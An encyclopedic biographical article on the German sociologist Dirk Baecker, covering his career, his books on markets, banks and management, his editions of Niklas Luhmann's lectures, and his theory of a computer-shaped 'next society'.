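# Dirk Baecker: sociologist of the "next society", from Niklas Luhmann's Bielefeld to artificial intelligence

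## Education, university posts and present role

Dirk Baecker (born in Karlsruhe in 1955) is a German sociologist who has applied the systems theory of his teacher, Niklas Luhmann, to firms, banks, universities, theatres and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He is best known for the idea that the computer is producing a "next society", as different from modern society as modernity was from antiquity.

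His audience extends well beyond universities. Berliner Gazette's undated author note, *Dirk Baecker*, says he has a reputation as the "pop star" of Berlin's intellectual scene and regularly appears at the Hebbel theatre. *KI, Digitalisierung und Gesellschaft* (2026), in the national daily taz, covered his new book, *Digitalisierung*.

### Luhmann's theory, as far as Baecker needs it

Luhmann (1927–1998) taught at Bielefeld and spent some thirty years on a single theory of society. In that theory, society consists of communications, each of which connects to earlier ones and makes later ones possible. A communication is an event with three components: a piece of information, the act of uttering it, and an understanding that tells the two apart. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a customer that the shop closes at six. The information is the closing time, and the utterance is the shopkeeper's choice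 to mention it just then. The customer can respond to the information ("I thought it was seven") or to the utterance ("Are you throwing me out?"), but no communication has taken place unless the customer can tell them apart. The understanding need not be correct. A customer who wrongly hears a rebuke has still understood in Luhmann's sense, and the conversation goes on from there.

Luhmann places people in society's environment, which means that society depends on them without containing them. A shopkeeper's irritation, for example, stays in the shopkeeper's head, and the customer has only the words and the glance to go by. Bodies live and minds think, but a thought can enter a conversation only when somebody communicates it, and by then it is no longer a thought. Newcomers tend to balk at this separation, and *Zum Thema* (2023), an editorial in a German journal of the history of ideas, describes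 its effect on the reader as a small humanist injury. People still matter in Luhmann's theory, since communication would stop at once without minds to take part in it. Baecker has kept the separation forty years after his doctorate. In *Digitalisierung*, Baecker (2026) still assigns living to people and imparting to communication, and adds calculating, which he assigns to machines.

Luhmann's picture of modern society builds on this. Communications fall into separate systems according to the problem they deal with, which he calls functional differentiation. With a new medicine, science deals with whether the claim that it works is true, the law with whether the maker may sell it, and the economy with whether anybody pays for it. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Money can fund a trial but cannot make its result true, and a court can ban a drug without refuting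 the claim that it works. No system stands above the rest to coordinate them. Older societies did have a top, in the nobility or the royal court, and they gave each person one fixed place. A modern person is a patient in the morning and a voter in the afternoon, and belongs wholly to neither medicine nor politics. This makes it less odd not to count whole persons as parts of society.

Firms, ministries and universities are also social systems. Luhmann takes these organisations to consist of decisions, a special kind of communication. Each decision rests on earlier ones and prepares later ones. Much of Baecker's work is about the gap between the single organisation and the society around it. He does not expect the modern order to last. TU Dresden's *Institutskolloquium* (2018), the notice for a guest lecture, describes the next society as one that can no longer cope in the modern way and is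 moving away from functional differentiation.

### From economics to Bielefeld

According to Suhrkamp's *Dirk Baecker*, the biography on his main publisher's website, Baecker studied sociology in Cologne and Paris. He also studied economics and economic history. His 1982 diploma from Cologne was in economics with a social-science emphasis, and his university in Paris, Paris-IX Dauphine, specialises in economics and management. He still draws on both disciplines when he introduces himself. In *Der Durkheim-Test*, a keynote in Leipzig, Baecker (2026) contrasted the economist, who looks for solutions such as lower transaction costs (the costs of arriving at a deal), with the sociologist, who looks in the same place and finds problems.

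He wrote his doctorate with Luhmann at Bielefeld from 1982 to 1986. From 1990 to 1992 he worked there on his habilitation, the further qualification that traditionally opens the way to a German professorship. Suhrkamp gives 1986 to 1992 for both, probably because he finished the doctorate in 1986 and the habilitation in 1992. He also published two books in this period, one about markets and one about banks.

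Most of his stays abroad in the following years also had to do with money. In 1990/91 he was a visiting scholar at Stanford, with a research project on how banks manage risk. In 1994 he visited the Department of Accounting and Finance at the London School of Economics. He had already published an article called "The Writing of Accounting" in the *Stanford Literature Review* in 1992, according to his own list of publications, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (Baecker, 2023). He also spent time at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Neither Suhrkamp nor Zeppelin University's press release on his later move there, *Professor Dr. Dirk Baecker an die Zeppelin Universität berufen* (2007), gives a date for the Johns Hopkins stay, but the press release lists it before London.

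From 1993 to 1996 he held a Heisenberg grant, which the German Research Foundation gives to scholars who qualify for a chair but do not yet have one. From 1995 to 1997 he was also a visiting professor of sociology in Vienna, and he took up his first chair before that post ended.

### Two private universities

German universities are overwhelmingly public. Baecker has held all his chairs at two small private ones.

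The first was Witten/Herdecke, in the Ruhr, where he had been a lecturer since 1991. In 1996 the university made him Reinhard Mohn Professor of Entrepreneurship, Business Ethics and Social Change. The chair, named after the publisher who built up the media company Bertelsmann, was in the department of business economics. Baecker didn't move to a chair of sociology until 2000, when he joined the *Studium fundamentale*, the general studies that Witten's students take alongside their own subject. Suhrkamp mistakenly leaves out the first post and lists him as professor of sociology from 1996. Zeppelin University's press release fits the longer version, because it gives the sociology chair as his last position at Witten.

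In September 2007 Baecker went to Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen, on Lake Constance, which was then four years old. Coursalytics' *Stephan Jansen*, a profile of the university's founding president, describes it as a state-recognised private foundation university, and Zeppelin University (2026) places itself between academia, business, culture and politics. Baecker took a new chair of cultural theory and analysis in a department that his *Forschung, Lehre, Verwaltung* lists as Communication and Cultural Management.

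In the 2007 press release, Baecker explained why a university that trains managers would want a theorist of culture. He said that nobody knows very exactly how what people so boldly call management works. Anyone who admits this, he argued, discovers that managers use skills to which research and teaching have paid far too little attention, and he thought cultural theory could help to teach these skills. He added that things happen between organisation and society that business economists do not dream of. "We have to reshuffle the academic cards", he said, and he credited Zeppelin with the courage to do it.

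Press releases about new professors are usually complimentary, so the stated reason for hiring Baecker may not be the only one. He also had a personal tie to the president who hired him, Stephan Jansen, who had studied at Witten and, according to Coursalytics, took his doctorate there in 2003 with Baecker as one of three supervisors. Karlshochschule's *Prof. Dr. Stephan A. Jansen* dates the presidency from 2003 to 2014. Still, the stated reason fits what Baecker had been publishing for more than a decade and what he went on to do at Zeppelin. In January 2011 he co-founded a bachelor's degree there in sociology, politics and economics, which combined his own two subjects, and he directed it from September 2013 to April 2015. During the same years he was a visiting professor at Basel (2009 to 2011) and, in November 2012, at Ashkal Alwan, an arts association in Lebanon.

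In May 2015 he returned to Witten/Herdecke to take a chair of cultural theory and management. The title combined cultural theory, the subject of his Zeppelin chair, with management, the field of the students he had taught in his first Witten chair. By 2020 he was also dean of the faculty of cultural reflection, according to re:publica's *#rp20 Speaker Dirk Baecker*, which announced his talk at that year's conference on digital society. Around this time he was an associated researcher in the innovation and entrepreneurship group at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. HIIG's *Dirk Baecker, Prof. Dr* now lists him as a former associated researcher.

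### What teaching managers did to the work

Baecker's interest in business predates his time at Witten. He had an economics degree before he met Luhmann's theory at Bielefeld, and the banking project at Stanford began before he first lectured at Witten. The titles in his publication list suggest a later shift from explaining the economy to writing for managers. His books up to 1993 are about how the economy works, including what information does in a market, what banks trade in and what form an enterprise has. *Postheroisches Management: Ein Vademecum*, published in 1994, three years into the lectureship, is a handbook to carry around, meant for people who have to run something. Baecker uses the word "postheroic" to criticise the idea of the manager as a hero who sees everything and decides alone.

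He had already begun to write for that public. In a 1992 piece for the business magazine *gdi-Impuls*, he argued that complexity is the solution, not the problem. Reversing a standard complaint in this way is typical of how he addresses practitioners. He published volumes on organisation and management in 1999, 2003 and 2011, with a short book on leadership in between.

Luhmann's theory makes the manager's job look strange, which seems to be what held Baecker's interest. If an organisation consists of its own decisions, nobody can steer it from outside. A consultant's report is one more communication, which the organisation's next decisions may or may not take up. One essay in the 2003 volume is accordingly about what a consultant does in a self-organising system. Managers are inside the organisation, but their orders don't work by themselves either, since other people's later decisions determine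 what becomes of them. A 2011 essay describes management as a disturbance in the system. This is a more modest role than business schools usually present, though a disturbance in the right place can matter a great deal.

Baecker has also written about universities. His collection *Wozu Universität?* ("What is the university for?", 2023) contains essays on the prospects of an economics faculty, small universities, the "Witten spirit" as a form of organisation, and the university as an algorithm.

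Baecker co-founded the Management Zentrum Witten, a centre for training managers and consultants, and was involved with it from 2000 to 2011. *Dirk Baecker*, an author page by the publisher Diaphanes, describes it as a consulting firm. The two descriptions could both be accurate, but the first fits better with his other work at the time, which was mostly teaching. From 2007 to 2012 he also co-edited the yearbook *Revue für postheroisches Management*, named after his 1994 book.

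### The journals

Baecker's longest-running commitment outside his professorships is *Soziale Systeme*, a journal of sociological theory that shares its title with Luhmann's main work of 1984. He has co-edited it since its first volume in 1995. Rudolf Stichweh, a fellow editor and Bielefeld sociologist, dates his own editorship from 1994 in the University of Bonn's *Curriculum vitae*, presumably because preparations began before publication.

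The journal was a place to try systems theory on subjects that Luhmann had treated briefly or not at all, and the issues that Baecker edited or co-edited closely follow his own interests. He edited the first, on systems theory for business and the firm, with the economist Michael Hutter in 1999. Issues on management and the sociology of emotion followed in 2002 and 2004. In 2007 he and three colleagues devoted a double issue to Luhmann's *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft*, ten years after its publication. A later issue, on the joint design of risk in finance and production, returned to the theme of the Stanford project after a quarter of a century. He also sits on the board of *Cybernetics & Human Knowing*, for which he co-edited an issue on applications of Luhmann.

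Baecker also edited *Soziologie*, the quarterly of the German sociological association, from at least the second issue of 2022 (Deutsche Gesellschaft für Soziologie, 2022) to the second of 2025. The quarterly goes to all the association's members, whatever their theory, so this post is better evidence that the wider discipline took him seriously than his editorship of a journal for systems theorists, who are one school among many in German sociology. His editorial in the second issue of 2025 ends by saying that the times are bleak, but that nobody will take over the work of observing them (Deutsche Gesellschaft für Soziologie, 2025). In the third issue of that year, his successor, Angelika Poferl, thanked him and the editorial staff for a perfect handover (Deutsche Gesellschaft für Soziologie, 2025).

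### Present role

In 2021 Baecker left the Witten chair and returned to Zeppelin University as senior professor of organisational and social theory. German universities use such posts to keep professors who have reached retirement age, usually for a limited time. His biographies do not make clear whether he still holds the post. Suhrkamp's biography and the one on its page for his new book, *Digitalisation* (2026), both end with his return to Witten in 2015. *Baecker, Dirk 1955-*, a record in KrimDok, a criminology catalogue at Tübingen, lists the senior professorship from 2021 with no end date.

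The most recent and most definite account is the speaker's biography for the keynote of 1 June 2026 in Data Week Leipzig's *The Program* (2026). It states that Baecker was senior professor at Zeppelin until 2025 and names no new post. Conference organisers normally get such texts from the speaker. Baecker's slides for the talk support this account, since he signed them with his title, his name and "Dresden", but no university. The catalogue record is weak evidence against it, because it dates from November 2025 and draws partly on Wikipedia.

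Baecker has kept his ties to Zeppelin University. The programme for its conference on Luhmann, held from 9 to 12 June 2026, lists him with Maren Lehmann and Jan Söffner as welcoming the guests (Zeppelin University, 2026).

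## Early books on markets and banks, and the editing of Luhmann

Baecker's first three studies of the economy deal in turn with the market, the bank and the firm. *Information und Risiko in der Marktwirtschaft* ("Information and risk in the market economy", 1988) is almost certainly his doctoral thesis, since he published no other book of his own between the doctorate and 1991. *Womit handeln Banken?* ("What do banks deal in?") followed in 1991, while he was working on his habilitation, but his habilitation thesis was the third book, *Die Form des Unternehmens* ("The form of the enterprise", 1993).

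### What a market lets people see

In the 1988 book, Baecker examines how people in a market can make decisions when nobody knows what the others will do. He treats this uncertainty as normal, whereas economists often treat missing information as a defect that keeps a market from working properly. He describes the market as an arrangement that lets people observe one another despite the uncertainty.

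A baker who sells a loaf for 4 euros may wonder whether customers would pay 4.50. He can't read their minds, but he can see that a rival across the street has just raised the price to 4.50 and still has a queue. From this he learns how another baker, who was watching him in turn, judged the same customers. Luhmann calls observing how somebody else observes "second-order observation". The American sociologist Harrison White had already argued in 1981 that producers guide their decisions by watching one another, because they can see each other's prices and volumes far better than they can see demand.

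Information of this kind doesn't remove the risk, because the queue shows what people have paid up to now and the baker has to decide about next year. If each baker takes the other's queue as a sign of growing demand and buys a second oven, both can be wrong without having been careless. Collecting all the information in one place wouldn't help much, since what each baker will do depends on what he expects the other to do. Baecker had been writing about this problem before the book came out. One of the essays he lists for 1987 is about steering in the market, and another, from 1988, is called "The improbability of the market economy". Luhmann calls something "improbable" when everybody takes it for granted but it could easily have failed to come about, and therefore needs explaining.

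In systems theory, the economy consists of payments, and the market is the economy as each firm or household sees it from its own position, rather than another participant beside them. For a baker, the price at the bakery across the street is part of the environment, but the competitor who sets it is also watching him. Luhmann described the market in much the same way in his own book on the economy, *Die Wirtschaft der Gesellschaft*, also published in 1988.

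Before Baecker, Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices pass on knowledge that no single person has, and John Maynard Keynes compared investors to people guessing what other people will guess. Baecker is closer to Keynes. For Hayek, buyers learn from a higher price of tin that tin has become scarcer, whatever the reason. In Luhmann's usage, which Baecker follows, a price is information only for an observer whom it surprises, and two observers can draw different conclusions from the same price. This makes it easier to understand why people in a market go wrong collectively, but the theory can't predict where a price will settle, which many economists would want it to do.

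Economic sociologists read the book. *Markedets århundrede*, a Danish study of the market economy, considers Max Weber, Karl Polanyi, Neil Fligstein, White and Luhmann as possible foundations and chooses Luhmann. Its account of Luhmann's economic theory includes a section on Baecker.

### What banks deal in

In *Womit handeln Banken?* ("What do banks deal in?", 1991), Baecker argues that banks deal in promises of money and the risks attached to them, rather than in money itself. A bank gives money now in return for a promise of money later, and the promise may be broken.

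An example with invented numbers shows what processing a risk involves. A baker borrows 10,000 euros from a bank for a year at 8 per cent. The bank got the money from a saver and promised 3 per cent in return. At the end of the year, the baker owes the bank 10,800 euros and the bank owes the saver 10,300. If the baker pays in full, the bank keeps 500 euros before costs. If the baker goes bankrupt and pays nothing, the bank loses 10,300 euros, because it still has to pay the saver.

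Suppose the bank makes a hundred loans like this one, so that it owes its savers 1,030,000 euros. If four borrowers go bankrupt, the other 96 pay 1,036,800 and the bank is still 6,800 ahead. If five go bankrupt, it receives 1,026,000 and is 4,000 short. The bank has combined a hundred uncertain promises into a total it can roughly calculate, without making any borrower more reliable, and it earns the difference between 8 and 3 per cent by doing so. The calculation depends on the borrowers failing for separate reasons. If they are all bakers and the price of flour doubles, twenty may fail in the same month.

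Baecker (1991) recommends that bankers base their business policy on the distinction between risk and danger, instead of the usual one between risk and safety. The terms come from Luhmann, whose *Soziologie des Risikos* appeared in the same year. A possible loss is a risk to someone who attributes it to their own decision, and a danger to someone it hits from outside. The loan to the baker is therefore a risk for the bank but a danger for the saver, who had no say in it.

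A banker who thinks in terms of safety may overlook that refusing the loan can also lose money, because the saver's 10,000 euros still cost the bank 300 euros a year. Taking the bakery building as security is not safe either, because its sale price depends on how many other banks are trying to sell buildings at that moment, which the first bank cannot control. In Baecker's view, no option is safe, and the bank can only choose which losses to risk itself and which to leave to the decisions of others.

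The advice was still relevant in 2008, when the publisher reissued the book and Baecker wrote a new preface connecting it with what was then happening on the financial markets. Banks had been selling bundles of mortgage loans to one another, and buyers who chose the top-rated bundles for safety had exposed themselves to lending decisions that other people had made, often badly. The distinction between risk and danger describes their mistake well, but they could not have used it to work out how many bundles were too many. The reissue, seventeen years after the first edition, also led to a review in English, *The Logic of the Banks* (Krause, 2010). Krause had to translate the quotations because no English edition existed.

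### Managing without a hero

In *Postheroisches Management* (1994), Baecker turns from the economy to managers. If a firm's deliveries keep arriving late, a heroic manager finds the culprit and issues an order. A postheroic manager assumes that sales, purchasing and the warehouse each have sensible reasons for what they do, and that they will work around an order from above. This manager instead gets the departments to take notice of each other's decisions, and keeps an argument going until the firm has learned something from it. Baecker doesn't want to abolish bosses. A later essay is titled "With the hierarchy against the hierarchy", and another argues for a culture in which people can admit mistakes. One objection to the book is that somebody must still answer for the result, and shareholders and courts will look for a person to hold responsible.

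Luhmann was also interested in such readers. From 1983 he met organisational consultants in Vienna, and over the following years they gave him their cases and he gave them what Baecker calls his theoretical impositions. Baecker describes these meetings in the opening chapter of the *Luhmann-Handbuch*, by Jahraus, Nassehi and colleagues (2012). In 1999 Baecker spoke on "Niklas Luhmann and the managers" at a Freiburg lecture series in Luhmann's memory, and he, Bolz and colleagues later published the lectures as a book.

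### The interviews of 1987

Baecker began editing Luhmann a year after his doctorate, with two volumes for Luhmann's sixtieth birthday. One of them, *Theorie als Passion* ("Theory as passion"), is a conventional Festschrift, a collection of essays by colleagues. Its title plays on *Liebe als Passion*, Luhmann's study of love. Baecker was one of five editors and contributed an essay on the memory of the economy.

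The other volume, *Archimedes und wir* (Luhmann, 1987), which Baecker edited with Georg Stanitzek, contains ten interviews with Luhmann on subjects including love, Marx, politics and his card index. Most came from newspapers, magazines and the radio, several of which had used only shortened versions. Four had appeared in Italy, and Baecker translated them into German. One was new, a long conversation in which Stanitzek pressed Luhmann on why art played so small a part in his work. Luhmann remarked that in modern society one can live very well without religion and perhaps without art, but not without law or money. When Stanitzek said that artists might dispute this, Luhmann replied that they would then have to suffer the consequences of disputing it.

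Luhmann's books contain few exchanges like this, and in their foreword the editors explain why they thought such conversations worth collecting. They argue that the two people in an interview are unequal, because the person answering knows far more, and that the interviewer makes up for this by changing the subject without warning. Neither knows what the other is thinking, so the information in an interview lies in the difference between question and answer. The editors also claim that science still needs speech, although scientists do their real work in writing. People who only read and write remain self-taught, because newcomers learn their way into a discipline through the hints and asides of conversation. A printed interview gives a wider public some of that introduction. The editors call these conversations experimental approaches to Luhmann's sociology.

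The claim is a little romantic, because a reader of an interview can't interrupt, and interrupting is a good part of being introduced to a subject. Still, it is the best statement of what Baecker would look for when he edited Luhmann's lectures fifteen years later.

### Working with Luhmann

By 1990 Baecker and Luhmann were publishing together. They wrote an article on the paths and detours of German sociology and a small book on art and architecture, *Unbeobachtbare Welt* ("Unobservable world"), with the painter Frederick Bunsen, who had first written to Luhmann after reading one of his essays. Luhmann seems not to have had Baecker in mind for such a book at first, since in October 1989 he wrote to another collaborator, Peter Fuchs, asking him to join in a small volume on "world art", perhaps with an artist. In the letter, which Fuchs quotes in the handbook by Jahraus and colleagues, Luhmann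 describes an earlier contact with Bunsen as dense communication, made easier by misunderstandings.

Bunsen's *Ein Kunstgegenstand entsteht zufällig* (1990), printed in a Bielefeld paper, contains parts of a radio discussion among the three authors and gives some idea of how they worked. Baecker asks the questions, starting with a puzzle from the art historian Ernst Gombrich: why could Picasso never make a hobby horse that people would take for an ordinary toy? Luhmann answers that such an object refers to the world as well as to itself, and that the world is a background nobody can point to as one points to a horse. Bunsen then returns to the practical work of making art with a story about an aerial he had pulled out of some bulky rubbish. He had to decide whether to give it ears only after it had bent into something like a spine.

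Baecker mostly acts like a pupil, asking Luhmann to explain what a thesis means or what follows from it. But he also pushes Luhmann further, asking towards the end whether aesthetics could replace its old basic concept of mimesis, the imitation of something given, with communication. Luhmann says yes. Luhmann wrote the foreword to Baecker's book on banks, which came out the year after this conversation.

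### From tape to print

Luhmann gave an introductory course on systems theory at Bielefeld in the winter of 1991/92 and a course on the theory of society the following winter, shortly before he retired. The Heidelberg publisher Carl-Auer sold recordings of both courses in sets of fourteen cassettes. Baecker turned the first course into a book, *Einführung in die Systemtheorie* ("Introduction to systems theory", 2002), which Peter Gilgen translated into English in 2013.

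Baecker's edition stays close to the tapes of Luhmann's lectures. According to the legal historian Marie Theres Fögen (2003), in *His Master's Voice*, he made slight corrections to the spoken text and added a short index of the central terms. In the edited text, Luhmann still announces at the start of an hour what he will cover, warns his students that they may not make quick progress with such a confusing theory, and ends with "Good, that should be enough for today".

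Baecker gave his reasons for publishing the lectures in a preface, which the Russian sociologist Alexander Filippov (2003) reports in *Теория систем*. Baecker was sure that Luhmann would never have published them as a book, but thought he would hardly have objected to their appearing as working materials. He also believed that the lectures show better than anything else where a theorist had to choose. Luhmann gave a similar reason for teaching as he did. At the end of the course, he told the students that people complained to him that systems theory allowed them only to stay outside it or to be swallowed whole. He therefore tried to point out the places where he could have decided differently.

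Filippov thought this a rare opportunity for readers to make their own decisions with the same materials, but only if they already accept some of the basic premises. That seems right, and it limits what even the best edition of the lectures can do for a sceptic.

Filippov had the impression that Luhmann gave Talcott Parsons, the American theorist with whom he had studied at Harvard, more space in the lectures than in any of his books. Luhmann explains at length why he thinks Parsons got stuck. Parsons held that every system must fulfil four functions, and he drew them as a table with four boxes. He then increasingly based his decisions on the need to fill the boxes rather than on problems in society. Filippov asked whether Luhmann's own theory avoids this problem and found no clear answer.

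Luhmann also told the students about his dispute with Humberto Maturana, the Chilean biologist who coined the term autopoiesis for the way a living system produces its own components. Luhmann had borrowed the term for society. Maturana objected that communications could be the components of a social system only if no communication could exist in isolation. Luhmann thought this was easy to show, and suspected that Maturana really objected to a theory that left living people out of society. He knew Maturana's views first-hand from a seminar they had taught together at Bielefeld in 1986/87. He also told the students not to expect too much of the concept, which he called a starting point for explanations that explains almost nothing by itself.

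Fögen recommended the book to people who had lost touch with modern theory, since it introduces them to it gently but still requires some effort. She suggested the cassettes for those who are often stuck in traffic. She missed the chance to ask questions, and doubted that the original audience had had much chance to, because the text is so dense. Luhmann himself asked many questions, including where in his card index he would find the card stating that all the other fifty or sixty thousand cards are wrong.

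Her complaint is about lectures in general and has little to do with Baecker's editing. The blurb for the 2023 reprint of Luhmann's *Einführung in die Systemtheorie*, as printed on the bookseller jpc's page, quotes only her praise, along with a reviewer in the consultants' journal *OrganisationsEntwicklung* who commended Baecker for sensitively preserving the rhythm of speech. A reprint after twenty-one years is better evidence of lasting interest in the book than a selective blurb.

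When Fögen wrote, the second course was still available only on tape. Baecker published it in 2005 as *Einführung in die Theorie der Gesellschaft* ("Introduction to the theory of society"). It deals with society as a whole, while the first course deals with systems in general. Luhmann gave it between two written versions of the same theory, a 1992 text for Italian universities and the two-volume *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* of 1997. The lectures therefore let readers see how he was developing his main book.

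### Manuscripts, an afterword and a life

Baecker had to turn Luhmann's spoken lectures into written sentences, though, as Filippov pointed out, anyone who distrusts the result can buy the tapes and compare. Others did much of the editing of the manuscripts Luhmann left when he died in 1998. André Kieserling edited the books on politics and religion, which appeared in 2000, and later a seminar text on love. Dieter Lenzen edited the book on education in 2002. These editors had to establish a text from sentences Luhmann had already written.

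Baecker returned to Luhmann's writings with *Kontrolle von Intransparenz* ("Control of intransparency", 2017), this time adding an afterword. The title refers to a problem that occupied Luhmann in his last years, namely how a complex system can act when it cannot see through itself, let alone its environment. The bank with its hundred borrowers and the postheroic manager both face this problem.

Baecker's chapter in the handbook is a short, dry account of Luhmann's life, with well-chosen details. It begins with Luhmann's dislike of biographies and takes its title, and some of its dates, from a sheet of career details that Luhmann kept in his office for people who asked. Baecker recounts that Luhmann turned down approaches from other universities, saying he might lose his card index in an accident on the way. In the late 1970s he advised the Christian Democrats on the future of the welfare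 state, but lost interest when they told him that voters needed to hear who was good and who was bad. He also founded a research centre on risk in Lecce with the legal scholar Raffaele De Giorgi, which consisted mainly of a room with a typewriter in an olive grove.

In the chapter, Baecker also sorts the thinkers who guided Luhmann by decade, from Edmund Husserl in the 1950s to George Spencer-Brown in the 1990s, and apologises for how rough the division is. He says nothing about his own years with Luhmann. For personal memories he refers readers to "Is the Berlin Zoo actually still there?", a volume he and Theodor Bardmann edited in 1999, the year after Luhmann's death. In the next chapter, Fuchs describes how Luhmann served visitors rose-hip tea and would start on the day's topic while he was still pouring.

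## The theory of the next society

Baecker (2007), in *Studien zur nächsten Gesellschaft*, bases his best-known theory on a few pages of Luhmann's *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft*, which he considers among the most speculative in the book. In those pages, Luhmann suggests that a new medium of dissemination, a technique that spreads communication, makes more communication possible than a society can handle at first. Baecker calls this excess a surplus of meaning. For example, when villagers who have only ever talked to each other get their first letters, they receive demands from strangers they can't question, and it no longer helps to judge a message by the face of the person bringing it.

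According to Luhmann, a society survives a new medium only if it develops a "cultural form", a shared way of deciding which communications to take up and which to ignore. The society's structure also has to change, because otherwise, Baecker writes, the medium stays confined to marginal uses. Luhmann meant the idea to cover money, power, truth and love too, but both he and Baecker demonstrate it only on media of dissemination.

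Baecker had connected Luhmann with the computer before 2007, in the essay "Niklas Luhmann in der Gesellschaft der Computer" ("Niklas Luhmann in the society of computers"), which is included in a 2004 collection. In *Die Beratung der Gesellschaft*, he credits Luhmann and the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells with diagnosing a "computer society".

The name "next society" comes from the management writer Peter Drucker, who used it in *The Economist* in November 2001. Baecker takes Drucker to mean a society that is reacting to the computer. Drucker himself put the ageing of rich countries first, so Baecker borrowed the name more than the content. Räwel, another systems theorist, later also kept Drucker's term but used it for a society with quite different features. Baecker also likes the word "next" itself. "Modern" is related to "mode", a passing state among other passing states. In the next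 society, he expects, people will look for a next step, glance around from there, and then look for another.

### Four media, four societies

Baecker distinguishes four epochs, each with its own medium.

| Medium | Society | Surplus | Cultural form | Main structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Tribal | Reference | Boundaries, guarded by magic | Similar tribes side by side |
| Writing | Ancient | Symbols | Purpose | Ranks |
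| Printing | Modern | Critique | Restless balance | Functional systems |
| Computer | Next | Control | Form | Networks |

Speech lets people refer to things that are not there, such as a dead grandfather, a spirit or a plan for next winter. Listeners can check very little of this. Tribal societies deal with this surplus of meaning by drawing boundaries around who may speak of what, and the shaman uses magic to guard those boundaries.

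Writing carries words beyond the people present, so symbols accumulate with no speaker there to explain them. Baecker credits Aristotle with the method for dealing with them, which is to ask what purpose a statement serves and whether it uses suitable means. The question is valuable partly because it lets people reject things, as they did with magic, until then one of the main ways of orienting themselves in the world. The idea of purpose also suited a society of ranks, because Aristotle gave everything its proper place.

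Printing multiplies texts, and readers who compare them find contradictions that the authors did not intend. Readers criticise, authors correct, and each correction unsettles something else. No fixed scheme of purposes can keep up. Baecker finds the modern answer in Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which he reads as advice to stop fearing the unrest and treat it as one's own. Modern systems similarly keep their balance by continuing to operate. A firm judges an investment by whether it will be able to invest again afterwards, and a scientist whose hypothesis fails moves on to another. In Baecker's picture of functional differentiation, people now arrange the world by subject, as librarians arrange books.

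People see communications on a computer screen without knowing who produced them, where or how. Baecker's article *Communication with Computers* (2007) follows Luhmann in attributing this to the separation of data entry from data retrieval, which also separates utterance from understanding. For example, a loan applicant types in his income and a bank clerk reads a score of 640 on her screen, but nobody uttered that number. She can decide only whether it is useful to her here and now.

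The computer produces a surplus of control, because it records almost everything and lets many people check on one another at once. For example, a delivery firm tracks its rider, the customer rates him, and the rider logs his own hours in case of a dispute over pay. Baecker describes the next society as a population of such "control projects", which help and obstruct one another without a common plan. He calls this order ecological, because it consists of unlike neighbours and nothing above them holds them together. It reminds him a little of tribal life, although control projects, unlike tribes, don't resemble one another.

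Baecker's candidate for the new cultural form is "form" itself, which the English mathematician George Spencer-Brown defined as a distinction whose definite side always comes with an indefinite one. A clerk who thinks this way uses the score but remembers that she doesn't know what went into it. Baecker calls this only the most promising candidate so far and doubts that anybody has found the right one yet.

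### The university in each epoch

The essays in *Studien* apply the scheme to the theatre, architecture, work, organisations, the university, images and the family. Baecker calls these "one-time inventions", which exist in every society but take a different shape in each. Even a tribe should therefore have a counterpart to the university, most likely initiation, in which elders tell the young what they may now know and whom they must not tell.

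Baecker (2017) discusses the seven liberal arts of antiquity and the Middle Ages in *Agilität in der Hochschule*. Grammar, rhetoric and dialectic dealt with communication, while arithmetic, geometry, astronomy and music dealt with the world. The pupils came from noble families, which had already brought them up. They learned to argue and to measure because free men needed both skills to stay free and to rule, so the curriculum passed Aristotle's test of purpose. Medieval universities also made learning a third power beside the Empire and the Church. Baecker thinks they adopted their own ranks mainly to negotiate with the other two on equal terms.

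Once students could own the books their lecturer read aloud, they could compare him with his rivals. A modern university therefore can't hand down a finished body of knowledge. In Baecker's account, the idea of "the whole of knowledge" still serves there to warn researchers against studying anything in isolation, since every scientific thought needs others to complete it.

Baecker expects the university of the next society to become a platform, both a technical infrastructure and an organisation, on which projects have to prove themselves. A seminar might take a commission from a city, work on it intensively for three weeks, show the city a draft and then start again. Computer networks would replace hierarchy in giving research and teaching an order that outsiders recognise. This works only as long as the machines leave room for human initiative. Otherwise, he warns, they will carry out the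 commissions themselves, faster and better, and merely test how people respond.

But in the same article, Baecker argues that universities have worked as networks for as long as they have dealt with science and the professions, and that they have only ever half-heartedly obeyed their own hierarchies. If he is right, a university organised as a network is weak evidence that a new epoch has begun.

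### The gap that the computer leaves

Baecker's *4.0 oder Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt* ("4.0, or the gap that the computer leaves", 2018) takes its number from a count of epochs in which speech is 1.0, writing 2.0 and printing 3.0. The book applies the theory to politics, the economy, consumption, art, science, religion, education and love. It also compares digitalisation with what Baecker calls the project of modernity, the attempt to include the whole population in politics, law, the economy, education and culture. Some people hope that computers will at last give everyone access. Others fear that taking part will stop being a choice, because data collection includes everybody anyway. Baecker presents variations on this question without settling it.

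The title echoes *Die Lücke, die der Teufel läßt* ("The gap that the devil leaves"), a book by the writer and film-maker Alexander Kluge, with whom Baecker published a volume in 2003. The gap is most likely the one between a calculation and what people do with its result. In *Form und Medium der Digitalisierung*, Baecker describes an app as having a digital underside, which does the calculating, and an analogue surface, which people see and touch. The underside runs in a loop until somebody does something. Bodies, minds and social situations have to supply what the calculation leaves out. For example, a route planner can work out the fastest way home, but the driver knows that the child in the back seat is about to be sick.

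Most of the fields Baecker covers in *4.0* are Luhmann's functional systems, which is odd in a book about the society that comes after them. He can answer that they are one-time inventions and older than modernity. But a sceptic could take the table of contents as evidence that functional systems are still the most convenient way to describe society.

### Form, network and observer

Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form* (1969) begins with an instruction to draw a distinction. If a pair of brackets stands for the mark that does so, two rules are enough to start calculating:

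Naming something twice adds nothing to naming it once, which is written ( )( ) = ( ). Crossing a boundary and crossing back returns one to the starting point, which is written (( )) = blank.

Spencer-Brown calls it re-entry when a distinction appears inside itself. The simplest case is the equation f = (f). If f is marked, (f) becomes (( )), which is blank, so f is unmarked. If f is unmarked, (f) becomes ( ), so f is marked, and therefore no fixed value works. Spencer-Brown lets the value alternate, which turns the contradiction into a sequence in time, and he compares such values with the imaginary numbers in ordinary algebra.

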